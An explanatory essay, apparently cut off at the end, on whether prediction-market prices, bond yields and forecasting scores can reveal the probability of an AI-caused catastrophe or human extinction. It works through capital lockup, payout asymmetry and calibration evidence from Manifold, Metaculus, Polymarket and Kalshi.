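# Can Market Prices Reveal the Probability of an AI Catastrophe?

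## How a price can express a probability

Economists often estimate how likely an event is from the prices of things whose value depends on it. The prices of election contracts, government bonds and company shares all reflect what buyers and sellers expect. Researchers and investors have begun to ask whether such prices also contain information about artificial intelligence, particularly the risk of an AI catastrophe (a disaster caused by AI that kills a large number of people) and of extinction (the death of all humans).

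They ask partly because experts disagree so widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He called this a personal estimate, and he considers current risks low, as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that the risk of human extinction from any cause over ten years is about one in ten million, which makes Hubinger's figure at least a million times higher. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected other estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" from Yann LeCun,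 the founder of AMI Labs.

This spread exists partly because some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. But estimates still differ when the definition is fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if AI progresses rapidly. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project with 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A 2022 forecasting tournament found a similar but smaller gap in estimates of extinction.

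Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that numbers like Hubinger's are not based on data. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. People who make these guesses lose nothing by being wrong, at least not soon. A market price seems like a better source for a probability because traders lose money when they guess badly.

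### A contract that pays $1

The simplest case is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen by a set date. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not, so anyone who holds one of each collects $1 either way.

Suppose the YES share costs 20 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects an average payout of 30 cents, so they buy and push the price up. Another who puts it at 10% buys NO shares at 80 cents, expecting an average payout of 90 cents, and pushes the YES price down. If the price settles at 20 cents, it is natural to read it as a probability of 20%.

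This works rather well for ordinary events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, found that market forecasts were typically fairly accurate and beat most moderately sophisticated benchmarks. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, studied contracts on monthly US inflation from Kalshi, a real-money exchange. The average forecast implied by their prices had a root-mean-square error of about 0.17 percentage points for headline inflation, compared with 0.33 for repeating the previous month's figure. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examined sports contracts on the same exchange and concluded that the price of a single contract behaves like a probability in the middle of the contract's life, but not in its last minutes.

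Such findings usually rest on a test of calibration. If prices are well calibrated, about a fifth of all contracts that trade at 20 cents should resolve YES. Checking this requires a large set of settled contracts, which does not exist for human extinction. Any trust in extinction prices therefore has to come from the theory of why prices track probabilities, and from checking whether the theory's conditions hold.

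### What the reading takes for granted

Reading 20 cents as 20% requires that:

1. a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens;
2. waiting for the payout costs nothing;
3. informed traders can trade enough to move the price;
4. someone can judge the outcome and pay the winners.

A price can misstate a probability when money is worth more to people in one outcome than in another. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because the money arrives when they need it most, so reading the premium as a probability would overestimate how often fires happen. Prices of bets on disasters can overstate the probability for the same reason, but if nobody could spend the payout, the price would understate it.

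Waiting for settlement affects prices even when nobody doubts the outcome. On Polymarket, another prediction market, NO shares on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded for months at around 96 cents, which taken literally implies a 4% chance that he would. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) attribute this discount to capital lockup. A buyer at 96 cents stood to earn about 4.2%, but only by leaving money on the platform for most of the year, when it could have been used elsewhere. They treat prices as discounted probabilities, with the price equal to the probability times a factor, at most 1, that tends to shrink the further away settlement is.

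The requirement about informed traders hides a question of its own, which is whose probability the price is supposed to be. Traders disagree, or they would hardly trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a case in which the price equals the traders' average belief exactly. Their traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less in proportion to how much a trader already has. The event touches their wealth only through the bet. At price p, a trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

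y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Take three traders with $100 each who believe 10%, 20% and 30%. At 20 cents the most confident one wants 62.5 shares, the least confident one wants to sell 62.5, and the third stays out. Supply meets demand at the average belief. Now give the 10% trader $400. The price drops to 15 cents, although nobody has learned anything, because the market weights beliefs by wealth.

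The result changes more if traders have a different attitude to risk. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) assumes that traders care only about expected profit and spend their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. When YES costs 20 cents, a dollar buys five YES shares but only 1.25 NO shares, so demand for the two is equal when a fifth of the money is on YES. If budgets don't depend on beliefs, a 20-cent price therefore means that 20% of traders think the event more than 20% likely. The price doesn't show how far beliefs are from 20%, so the average belief can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price. At 20 cents, that range is 4% to 36%.

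Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the extreme case. They found that when traders have ordinary aversion to risk, the gap between price and average belief is generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. The gap widens as the price nears zero or $1, and when beliefs are more scattered. They also warn that this result may not hold when beliefs are very dispersed, especially when traders fall into two camps. Opinion on AI extinction is divided in much this way. Manski's interval narrows in absolute terms as the price approaches zero, but for small risks the ratio between its two ends matters more. At a price of 2 cents, the interval runs from 0.04% to nearly 4%, a hundredfold range.

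All of this assumes that trading is easy. Angelini lists fees, thin trading, the gap between buying and selling prices, and market power among the usual reasons for caution. A trader with excellent information but only $500 will not correct a price on which others have staked millions.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) points out that platforms differ substantially in how they specify and resolve events, so two contracts with similar titles may be bets on different things. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. Disputes can go to a vote. If the question were "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", voters could disagree about many things, including what counts as a cause.

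### The value of a dollar in each future

Finance has a general rule that covers the first two conditions and extends beyond betting contracts to bonds and shares:

price today = expected value of (discount factor × payout)

The discount factor here is the stochastic discount factor, called "stochastic" because it differs between possible futures, or states. Its value in a state is what investors would pay today for $1 delivered only in that state, divided by the state's probability. It is high in states where people are poor and an extra dollar matters a lot, low where they are rich, and zero where money is useless.

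In this example, an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, everyone agrees on that probability, and there are no fees. The table gives the prices of the two shares under three assumptions about money.

| If the event happens, a dollar is worth | Discount factor if it happens | Discount factor if it does not | YES price | NO price | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.98 | 0.98 | 19.6¢ | 78.4¢ | 98¢ |
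| more, because people are poorer | 1.50 | 0.85 | 30¢ | 68¢ | 98¢ |
| less, because people are richer | 0.50 | 1.10 | 10¢ | 88¢ | 98¢ |

Each YES price is 0.20 times the discount factor in the state where the event happens, and each NO price is 0.80 times the discount factor in the state where it doesn't. The probability is 20% in every row, yet the YES share costs three times as much in the second row as in the third. Someone who sees only the 30-cent price cannot tell whether the event is 20% likely and would leave people poorer, or about 31% likely and would not change the value of money.

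Dividing a YES price by 98 cents, the price of a guaranteed dollar, gives what economists call the risk-neutral probability, which is 20%, 31% and 10% in the three rows. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) describes the prices of event contracts as probabilities in this sense. These probabilities are rescaled prices, and *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) cautions that they do not necessarily match how often events happen.

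As the last column shows, one YES and one NO share together cost 98 cents. The pair pays $1 whatever happens, so it is a small bond that returns about 2% over the year. (An exchange that issues the pair for $1 and pays no interest will hold the sum near $1 instead, so its customers forgo the interest.) The price of a safe bond that pays $1 is thus the average discount factor across all states. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study bonds because their payouts are fixed, so a change in a bond's price reflects a change in the discount factor, whereas a company's share price also moves with expected profits.

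The relevant return is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of the year. Ordinary bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so working out their real return requires a forecast of inflation. Inflation-linked bonds, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), do not require one. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is itself a real interest rate. If 80 cents today buys a payment in ten years that will be worth what a dollar is worth now, the real yield is about 2.3% a year.

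People who look for AI forecasts in bond yields usually rely on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what traders know. As with the 20-cent share, anyone with better information can profit by trading, and the trading moves the price until the opportunity is gone. In the strong form that Manski discusses, the price summarizes all the private information that traders hold. He notes that the formal demonstrations assume a lot: traders start from the same view of the world, observe different evidence, update on it correctly and then learn from the price as well. Whether investors are well informed about AI is disputed. The hypothesis also concerns only the information that prices reflect, so a price can differ from the probability even in an efficient market. In the second row of the table, every trader knows the true probability and the market is perfectly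 efficient, but the YES share still costs 30 cents for a 20% chance.

### Extinction, catastrophe and transformation

What a price can say about AI depends on which outcome is in question, because money fares so differently afterwards.

If people place no value on payouts nobody will be alive to receive, the discount factor after extinction is zero, and the YES share is worth nothing at settlement however likely extinction is. Information about extinction therefore has to come from what people will give up beforehand, either in a bet where one side pays in advance or in the real interest rate, since people who doubt there will be a future have less reason to save for it. Andrews and Farboodi add that comparing two assets that pay out on the same date cannot reveal the risk, because a 20% chance of extinction before then cuts a fifth off the price of each and leaves the ratio between them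 unchanged. The comparison has to be with money today.

An ordinary prediction market can price a survivable catastrophe if the exchange also survives, because people will be around to judge the contract and collect on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which the median expert thought 62% likely by 2050. A contract on that event would be easy to settle. After a much larger disaster, survivors might badly need the money, so the contract's price would overstate the probability (second row of the table). Safe bonds become more attractive for the same reason if they still pay out in a ruined economy. Fear of a survivable disaster can therefore lower real interest rates, while fear of extinction should raise them.

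Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did; some papers set the threshold at economic growth above 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi define it more broadly, as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, including effects that run through existential risk. Keeping extinction separate makes the prices easier to interpret. Contracts on technical milestones or growth figures provide direct evidence about transformative AI, while share prices provide indirect evidence through expected profits. Real interest rates are also indirect evidence, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, which pushes rates up. The prospect of extinction pushes rates up too. In an economy so rich that everyone could consume without constraint, another dollar would be worth nothing, so the discount factor would be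 zero, just as it would be after extinction.

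## Contracts that pay out only if humanity is gone

If a contract asks whether humanity will be extinct by the end of next year, a YES share is worthless to its owner even if it wins, while a winning NO share pays $1 to someone who can spend it. The economist Robin Hanson called this asymmetry an "obvious problem" for markets on the end of the world in *Refuge Markets* (Overcoming Bias), and Econlib (2012) described prophets of doom as people who expect to be right only in situations where nobody can reward them.

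If traders care only about money, the price of YES shares contains no information about extinction that a bond price doesn't already contain. Adjusting the price upwards therefore can't correct for the asymmetry.

### A NO share is a bond

A NO share should cost the same as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same day. Both pay $1 if people survive. If they don't, only the bond nominally pays, but no owner is alive to benefit, so a buyer has no reason to prefer one to the other.

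The general pricing rule gives the same answer. Write q for the probability of extinction by the settlement date, and m for the average discount factor in the futures where humanity survives. After extinction the discount factor is zero, so

bond = (1 − q) × m + q × 0 = (1 − q) × m

NO share = (1 − q) × m

YES share = q × 0 = 0

Here are the prices for a one-year contract when m is 0.98:

| Chance of extinction | Safe bond | NO share | YES share |
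|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0¢ | 98.0¢ | 0¢ |
| 1% | 97.0¢ | 97.0¢ | 0¢ |
| 10% | 88.2¢ | 88.2¢ | 0¢ |
| 20% | 78.4¢ | 78.4¢ | 0¢ |

Extinction risk lowers the prices of the NO share and the bond by the same amount, so anyone who knows the bond price learns nothing more from the contract. The risk-neutral probability, which is the YES price divided by the bond price, is zero in every row.

Subtracting the NO price from $1 doesn't give the probability of extinction either. A NO share could trade at 78 cents because there is a 20% chance of extinction within a year, or because the contract runs for twelve years at 2% interest in a world where extinction is impossible. Telling these cases apart requires knowing m, and anyone who studies bond prices faces the same problem.

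### Why nobody should trade

Suppose the exchange issues YES and NO shares in pairs, for which the two buyers must together pay $1, and it pays no interest on the money it holds. A YES buyer who cares only about money will pay nothing. The NO buyer will pay at most 98 cents, even if they rule out extinction completely, because 98 cents in a bond would also grow to $1 by the time the contract settles. Together they are at least 2 cents short, so no trade happens.

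Disagreement, the usual reason for trade, doesn't help here. If a pessimist thinks extinction 90% likely and an optimist thinks it 1% likely, the pessimist values a YES share at zero and a NO share at 9.8 cents, while the optimist values them at zero and 97 cents. Together they will still pay at most 97 cents for a pair. Greater fear of extinction lowers what the pessimist will pay for NO without raising what they will pay for YES.

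If the exchange invests the stakes and passes on the interest, the shortfall disappears. The NO share then pays $1 plus a year's interest, which is worth $1 today, so it sells for $1 and the YES share sells for nothing. Buying NO at that price is equivalent to putting $1 in a savings account. If YES traded at 5 cents instead, NO would cost 95 cents and return more than the savings account whenever humanity survives, so traders would keep buying NO until its price reached $1.

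A YES share can still have some value if it might win while people are around to collect. On Manifold, users write questions and trade on them, mostly in a play currency called mana. The site's question *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* resolves NO if at least one human is alive on January 1, 2030, and only biological creatures count as human. One user commented that if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, YES would win and its holders could collect. A trader might also hope that someone wrongly resolves the question YES. Either possibility would justify a small YES price, though neither involves a catastrophe.

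Contracts that mix extinction with lesser disasters have a related problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025, with only seven traders. A commenter there, apparently the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Traders who bet on yes can profit only in the narrower case where AI kills half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement", so the price can be low even if the risk of extinction is much higher.

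### Selling before the end

But traders don't have to hold a YES share until settlement. Someone who buys at 5 cents and sells at 10 cents a year later makes a profit they can spend. Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI is very likely to cause extinction, based a Manifold question on this idea. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the question asks whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but if people are still here in 2027, it settles as "N/A" and traders get their mana back. Until then, gains and losses count towards each trader's balance, so in practice traders are betting on how the price will move.

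Resale can bring the probability back into the price only if the last buyer has a reason to buy. On an ordinary extinction contract, someone who buys on the final day has nobody to sell to, so they pay nothing. A buyer on the day before knows this and pays nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to today. A slow catastrophe doesn't change this, because a YES holder who hoped to sell as the evidence mounted and enjoy the money for a few months would still need a buyer.

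This argument holds even if traders disagree about extinction, because someone who is sure of doom and someone who finds the idea silly agree that the share is worthless on the final day. The argument fails when traders are unsure what other traders will do. Suppose a speculator sees an even chance that somebody will pay 20 cents for a YES share in a year, perhaps as a joke. The share is then worth nearly 10 cents to the speculator, even if the speculator thinks extinction is impossible.

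The speculator's own fear of extinction makes the share less attractive. If interest is 2% and they are certain of finding that 20-cent buyer provided humanity survives the year, they will pay up to 19.6 cents when they see no risk of extinction, but only up to 15.7 cents when they see a 20% risk that everyone dies first.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the last buyer gets their stake back, so apart from the cost of waiting they can accept any price. The backward argument therefore no longer implies a price of zero, but the rule doesn't push the price towards the probability of extinction either. A price of 3% or 30% can persist if everyone expects it to.

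The resale argument is strongest if plenty of people trade at their honest estimates, whatever their reasons. Speculators then have to predict what those people will think, and the price should track expected future opinion. But the honest estimate falls as the deadline approaches. Say it is 20% over five years, with the same risk each year. If everyone is still alive after one year, the estimate for the remaining four is 16.3%, so someone who bought YES at 20 cents has lost almost 4 cents. With an ordinary event, the chance that it happens during the year and YES pays $1 makes up for exactly this loss, but nobody can collect the $1 after extinction. A speculator surrounded by honest traders should therefore sell YES, which pushes the price below honest opinion.

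Yudkowsky's question stood at 21% on September 27, 2023. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which tracks Manifold questions by who wrote them, lists a side bet on whether it would be higher in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026 that side bet traded at 12%, with 21 traders. It is a proper bet on future opinion, since people will be alive to collect either way. But its low price is weak evidence that anyone had become less worried. Even if the risk per year had stayed the same, the passage of time alone would have lowered the 21% to a little over half that by the third quarter of 2026.

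### The prices on Manifold

So a profit-seeking trader has little reason to buy YES, but people still do, some of them plainly for amusement. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists one question on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly. Other traders may want to make a statement, since a worried person can raise a publicly visible number with a small bet. Play money makes both easier, because traders can't cash out mana and mainly lose some standing on a website if they lose it.

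The largest question below, on extinction by 2100, had 814 traders in June 2026, according to Accrue. The two questions on 2030 come from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which is undated, so their prices may have changed a lot since it was written.

| What would have to happen | YES price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
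| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Yudkowsky's question, which settles as N/A in 2027) | 13% | not given | undated |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Martin Randall's question) | 5% | not given | undated |

Real-money versions seem to be rare or nonexistent. News coverage of Kalshi and Polymarket includes no example of an extinction contract, though a small listing could easily have gone unnoticed. The theory above would only partly explain an absence, because exchanges will evidently list contracts whose YES shares are very unlikely to pay out. Polymarket's customers, for example, traded for months on the return of Jesus Christ. Manifold came closest in March 2025, when it offered a second currency, sweepcash, on selected questions. Winners could redeem it for dollars minus a 5% fee. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that the incentive to bet NO is the same in either currency.

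### Polls weighted by play money

In a reply to Kendiukhov, one reader objected that traders in many of these markets can't benefit when their shares resolve YES, so the markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". The description fits some of them, such as Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, a question that has an answer only if everyone is dead. In May 2026, that market had nine traders and put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%.

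The prices of the larger questions also look more like survey answers than like probabilities that traders have corrected. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that questions on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%. It concludes that forecasters see little risk after 2060. That is possible, but prices would also look like this if people had one number in mind for "AI kills everyone" and paid little attention to the date.

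The price gap between the two questions on 2030 is more informative. If they were about an ordinary event, a trader could buy YES at 5 cents on one question and NO at 87 cents on the other, and collect $1 for 92 cents whatever happened. Such trades keep the prices of identical bets close together. With these questions, however, the 5-cent YES share is worth nothing after extinction, and the NO share never pays out because Yudkowsky's question resolves to N/A. The post suggests that the incentive to bet NO explains part of the gap, and that Yudkowsky's question may attract people who share his views.

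As long as humanity survives, the weights in this poll shift toward the less worried traders. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that anyone who greatly overestimates the risk of such a disaster can expect to lose their money gradually, while someone who underestimates it suffers nothing until the disaster arrives. Suppose the three traders from the earlier example, who have $100 each and believe 10%, 20% and 30%, trade on extinction within the year as if it were an ordinary event. The price is 20 cents, humanity survives, and the most worried trader ends up with $87.50 while the least worried has $112.50. If they trade again on the following year, the price is 19.2 cents, although nobody has changed their mind.

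If the risk of extinction is low, money should shift to traders who bet NO. On ordinary questions, YES sometimes wins and money shifts back to the traders who bet on it. But on extinction, anyone alive to check will find that NO has won every time, whether the true risk was 1% or 20% a year.

These prices may still be useful. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that a significant change in a forecast suggests something important has happened, and gives the example of a treaty after which risk estimates fall. This can hold even if the level is wrong, as long as the distortions stay roughly constant while the news arrives. A sudden move is better evidence on a question with hundreds of traders than on one with nine, where a single newcomer can shift the price. The post also says Yudkowsky's question may attract people who know more about AI risk than the average trader, in which case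 the higher number might be more accurate.

The 14% price may be above or below the probability traders believe, so it can't serve as a lower limit. Payout asymmetry pushes the price down, but people who buy YES to make a point push it up, and traders who could profit by correcting them have to leave their mana in a NO share until 2100. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that record comes from questions on which both sides can win, so it doesn't establish that this price is accurate.

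### Metaculus and the forecaster's score

Metaculus, another forecasting site, avoids the problem of tied-up money because it has no betting. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, writing on behalf of Metaculus, explained that forecasters instead receive a score and build up a track record and medals. But a score would be worth no more than money after extinction, which distorts forecasters' incentives in much the same way.

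Take a logarithmic score, which is a common way to reward accurate forecasts. A forecaster who reports probability r gets ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. If their true belief is q, they expect

q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)

and this is highest when r equals q, so honesty pays. For someone who believes 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected score of −0.33 and reporting 1% gives −0.47. Now suppose the event is extinction and the forecaster cares only about scores that someone will see. The first term disappears. Reporting 10% now gives −0.09 and reporting 1% gives −0.01, so the lower forecast wins. The best report of all is zero, and this is true for every belief short of certainty.

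According to the same commenter, Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on questions where extinction biases the incentives. The scoring doesn't reward them for doing so, but the request may still work reasonably well, because a score that arrives in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to misstate their beliefs today, and they don't have to risk money to be honest. The distant score also gives them little reason to think hard, so these forecasts are best read as a survey of people who enjoy forecasting.

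Metaculus forecasts are much lower than Manifold's. The Metaculus user jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100*, asked about extinction from any cause, and about 1,700 forecasters put the chance at 1% in November 2025. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, asked about AI alone, and 76 forecasters put the chance at 2% in October 2025. These two forecasts are compatible if a few thousand people might survive in some of the cases. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a third Metaculus forecast, a 7% chance that humanity will be extinct five years after the first general AI system. That is hard to reconcile with 1% by 2100 unless such a system is unlikely to arrive for most of the century.

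The probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 14% on Manifold, while the probability of extinction from any cause was 1% on Metaculus. The first can't be higher than the second, so the two figures are inconsistent unless opinion changed enormously in the seven months between the readings. In an election market, traders would profit from a gap that size and close it. Here a trader can bet against the 14% only by buying NO at 86 cents, in play money, and waiting until 2100 to collect.

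## Money tied up until a distant date

A long wait for the payout distorts prices even when everyone will be alive to collect and a dollar will be worth the same whether or not the event happens. A YES share can still trade far above the true probability for years, because people are reluctant to tie up their money by betting against it.

Call the true probability p, the YES price P, the annual return on a safe bond r and the number of years to settlement T. A trader who thinks YES is overpriced can buy a NO share for 1 − P, which pays 1 − p on average. In a bond, the same money would grow to (1 − P) × (1 + r)^T. The NO share is the better investment only if

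1 − p > (1 − P) × (1 + r)^T

which is the same as

P > 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

The right-hand side is a ceiling: the highest price that nobody has a reason to correct. Here it is for a return of 4% a year:

| True probability | 1 year left | 4 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8¢ | 14.5¢ | 32.4¢ | 62.5¢ |
| 1% | 4.8¢ | 15.4¢ | 33.1¢ | 62.9¢ |
| 10% | 13.5¢ | 23.1¢ | 39.2¢ | 66.2¢ |

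YES buyers also have to wait, so the price has a floor too. Buying YES beats the bond only if the price is below p / (1 + r)^T. With four years left, an event with a 1% chance can trade anywhere from 0.9 to 15.4 cents, and an event with a 50% chance anywhere from 43 to 57 cents. Both ranges are 14.5 cents wide, but the first lies almost entirely above the true probability. A NO share on an unlikely event costs many times as much as a YES share, so the people who would push the price down bear most of the cost of waiting.

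The same arithmetic gives the range of probabilities compatible with a given price. For a market that resolves in ten years, a price of 32 cents is compatible with a probability of zero to 47%, and a price of 3 cents with zero to 4.4%. A low price on a distant event can therefore rule out a high probability, provided someone would have bought YES if it were underpriced, but a high price can't rule out a low probability.

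### The return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is close to a pure case of capital lockup. It drew about $3.3 million in bets, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), and resolved NO. People who bought NO when the YES price peaked in April earned an annualized 5.5%, more than US Treasury bonds paid, as Coinlive reported. With about eight and a half months left, that return corresponds to a YES price just under 4 cents. For traders who could earn 4% elsewhere, lockup could justify a YES price of at most 2.7 cents on an impossible event, so bond returns don't explain about a cent of the peak price.

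The ceiling explains why people didn't buy more NO shares, but not why anyone bought YES. Some buyers may have been believers or joking. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, Eric Neyman proposed a motive that works even for someone certain that Jesus won't return. If better bets come along, holders of NO shares will sell them at a discount to raise cash. That raises the price of YES, so earlier buyers of YES can sell at a profit.

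Suppose traders accept a 4% annual return when nine months remain, so YES costs 2.9 cents. If they still accept 4% when three months remain, YES will cost 1 cent. But if an election has led them to demand 20% a year by then, NO will trade at 95.5 cents and YES at 4.5 cents, and anyone who bought YES at 2.9 cents will have gained more than 50%. One commenter on the post suggested a contract called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025", which would be purely a bet on how much traders will want money later in the year.

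Polymarket also has a contract on Christ's return before 2027. Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* listed it at 4 cents with 290 days left, when the 4% ceiling was 3.1 cents. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* listed it at 2.1 cents on June 12, 2026, which matches the ceiling for that day. Trading had reached $63.7 million by then, but only $1.8 million in bets remained open, so most of the trading probably came from people who weren't waiting for the year to end. On a platform like this, it would be hard to tell whether a 3-cent price on a disaster within the year reflected a probability above zero.

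### Accuracy and the time left

If waiting for a payout distorts prices, unlikely events should be overpriced and likely ones underpriced, and both errors should grow with the time left until the payout. Page and Clemen tested this in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), using 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting exchange that closed in 2013. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The errors were larger when more than 100 days remained.

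A 4% return elsewhere is too low to explain errors this large. Over 205 days, the average length of a market in the sample, traders would leave a 20-cent price on a 15.3% event uncorrected only if they wanted a return of nearly 11% a year. Some may well have wanted that much. Page and Clemen used the later half of their data to test a simple strategy of buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. It returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

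Page and Clemen's results at very low and very high prices are harder to explain. At 5% interest, nobody who trades for profit should trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents with a year or more to go. People traded at those prices anyway, and prices close to zero and $1 looked fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders were gamblers, or people who wanted the price to send a signal. Contracts on catastrophes often trade in the same low range, but this accuracy gives little reason to trust their prices, because it didn't come from informed people correcting mistakes for profit.

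In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le calculated a calibration slope, which is 1 when prices match how often events happen and higher when prices are too close to 50 cents. In Kalshi's data, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 when more than a month remained. At a slope of 1.32, with no other bias, events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. More than a month before settlement, the slope was 1.73 for politics and 1.37 for weather, but 0.96 for entertainment.

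Capital lockup would affect entertainment contracts too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The size of the error doesn't fit either. At 4% annual interest, lockup would justify a 20-cent price on a 14% event only if settlement were almost two years away, and Le's longest category starts at one month. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes another possible cause, in which the bias depends on the balance between private information and noise, which changes as news arrives. Unlikely outcomes are also often overpriced on contracts that settle within days, where traders lose almost no interest by waiting. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the study doesn't show what happens at the prices where Page and Clemen's theory fails.

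Prices can be biased in this way and still be the best forecast available. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. But those traders were predicting the two parties' vote shares, which usually puts prices near 50 cents. At that price, both sides stake about the same amount, so the costs of waiting roughly cancel.

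### Interest on staked money

Platforms can compensate traders for waiting by paying interest on their open positions. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. By December 2026, it was paying 3.50% to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. If the platform pays a rate i, the ceiling formula still works with (1 + r) / (1 + i) in place of 1 + r. When bonds return 4% and the platform pays 3.5%, the ceiling for an impossible event ten years away falls from 32 cents to under 5 cents.

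Too few long contracts have settled since the payments began to measure their effect on real prices. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran a simulation in which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, played ten traders with $10,000 each. Every trader received a noisy private clue about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Money they didn't stake went into a safe asset or a riskier one modeled on the stock market. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of wait (short or long) and interest (paid or not).

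| Time to settlement | Interest on stakes | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | no | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | no | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Interest removed about 83% of the extra error, which was small to begin with. The price ceiling for a 5% event two years away is about 12 cents, and an older model of lockup that Maresca extended predicted a price of about 11 cents. The simulated prices were much closer to the true probability. Prices climb towards the ceiling only if someone keeps buying YES for more than it is worth, and the simulation included no jokers or gamblers who might do so. Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely bet, which may have made the cost of waiting look smaller than it is.

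Maresca suggests that earlier studies may have mistaken real uncertainty about distant events for mispricing. But uncertainty alone wouldn't produce Page and Clemen's result, because traders who know little can still be well calibrated. The simulation shows more clearly that, without interest, traders kept most of their money out of the two-year market. A market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

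Actual interest schemes fall short of the simulated one. Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on 13 political events, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None concerned AI. Both platforms can change their rates at any time, so someone who bets on an event in 2036 can't count on ten years of interest. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current value, so if a trader spends $500 on shares and the price halves, the interest halves too. A bond would keep paying on the full $500.

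Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its prices for long-dated contracts were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that this was because only large accounts received interest and because the rate may have been well below what traders wanted.

### Loans, and stakes in bonds or stocks

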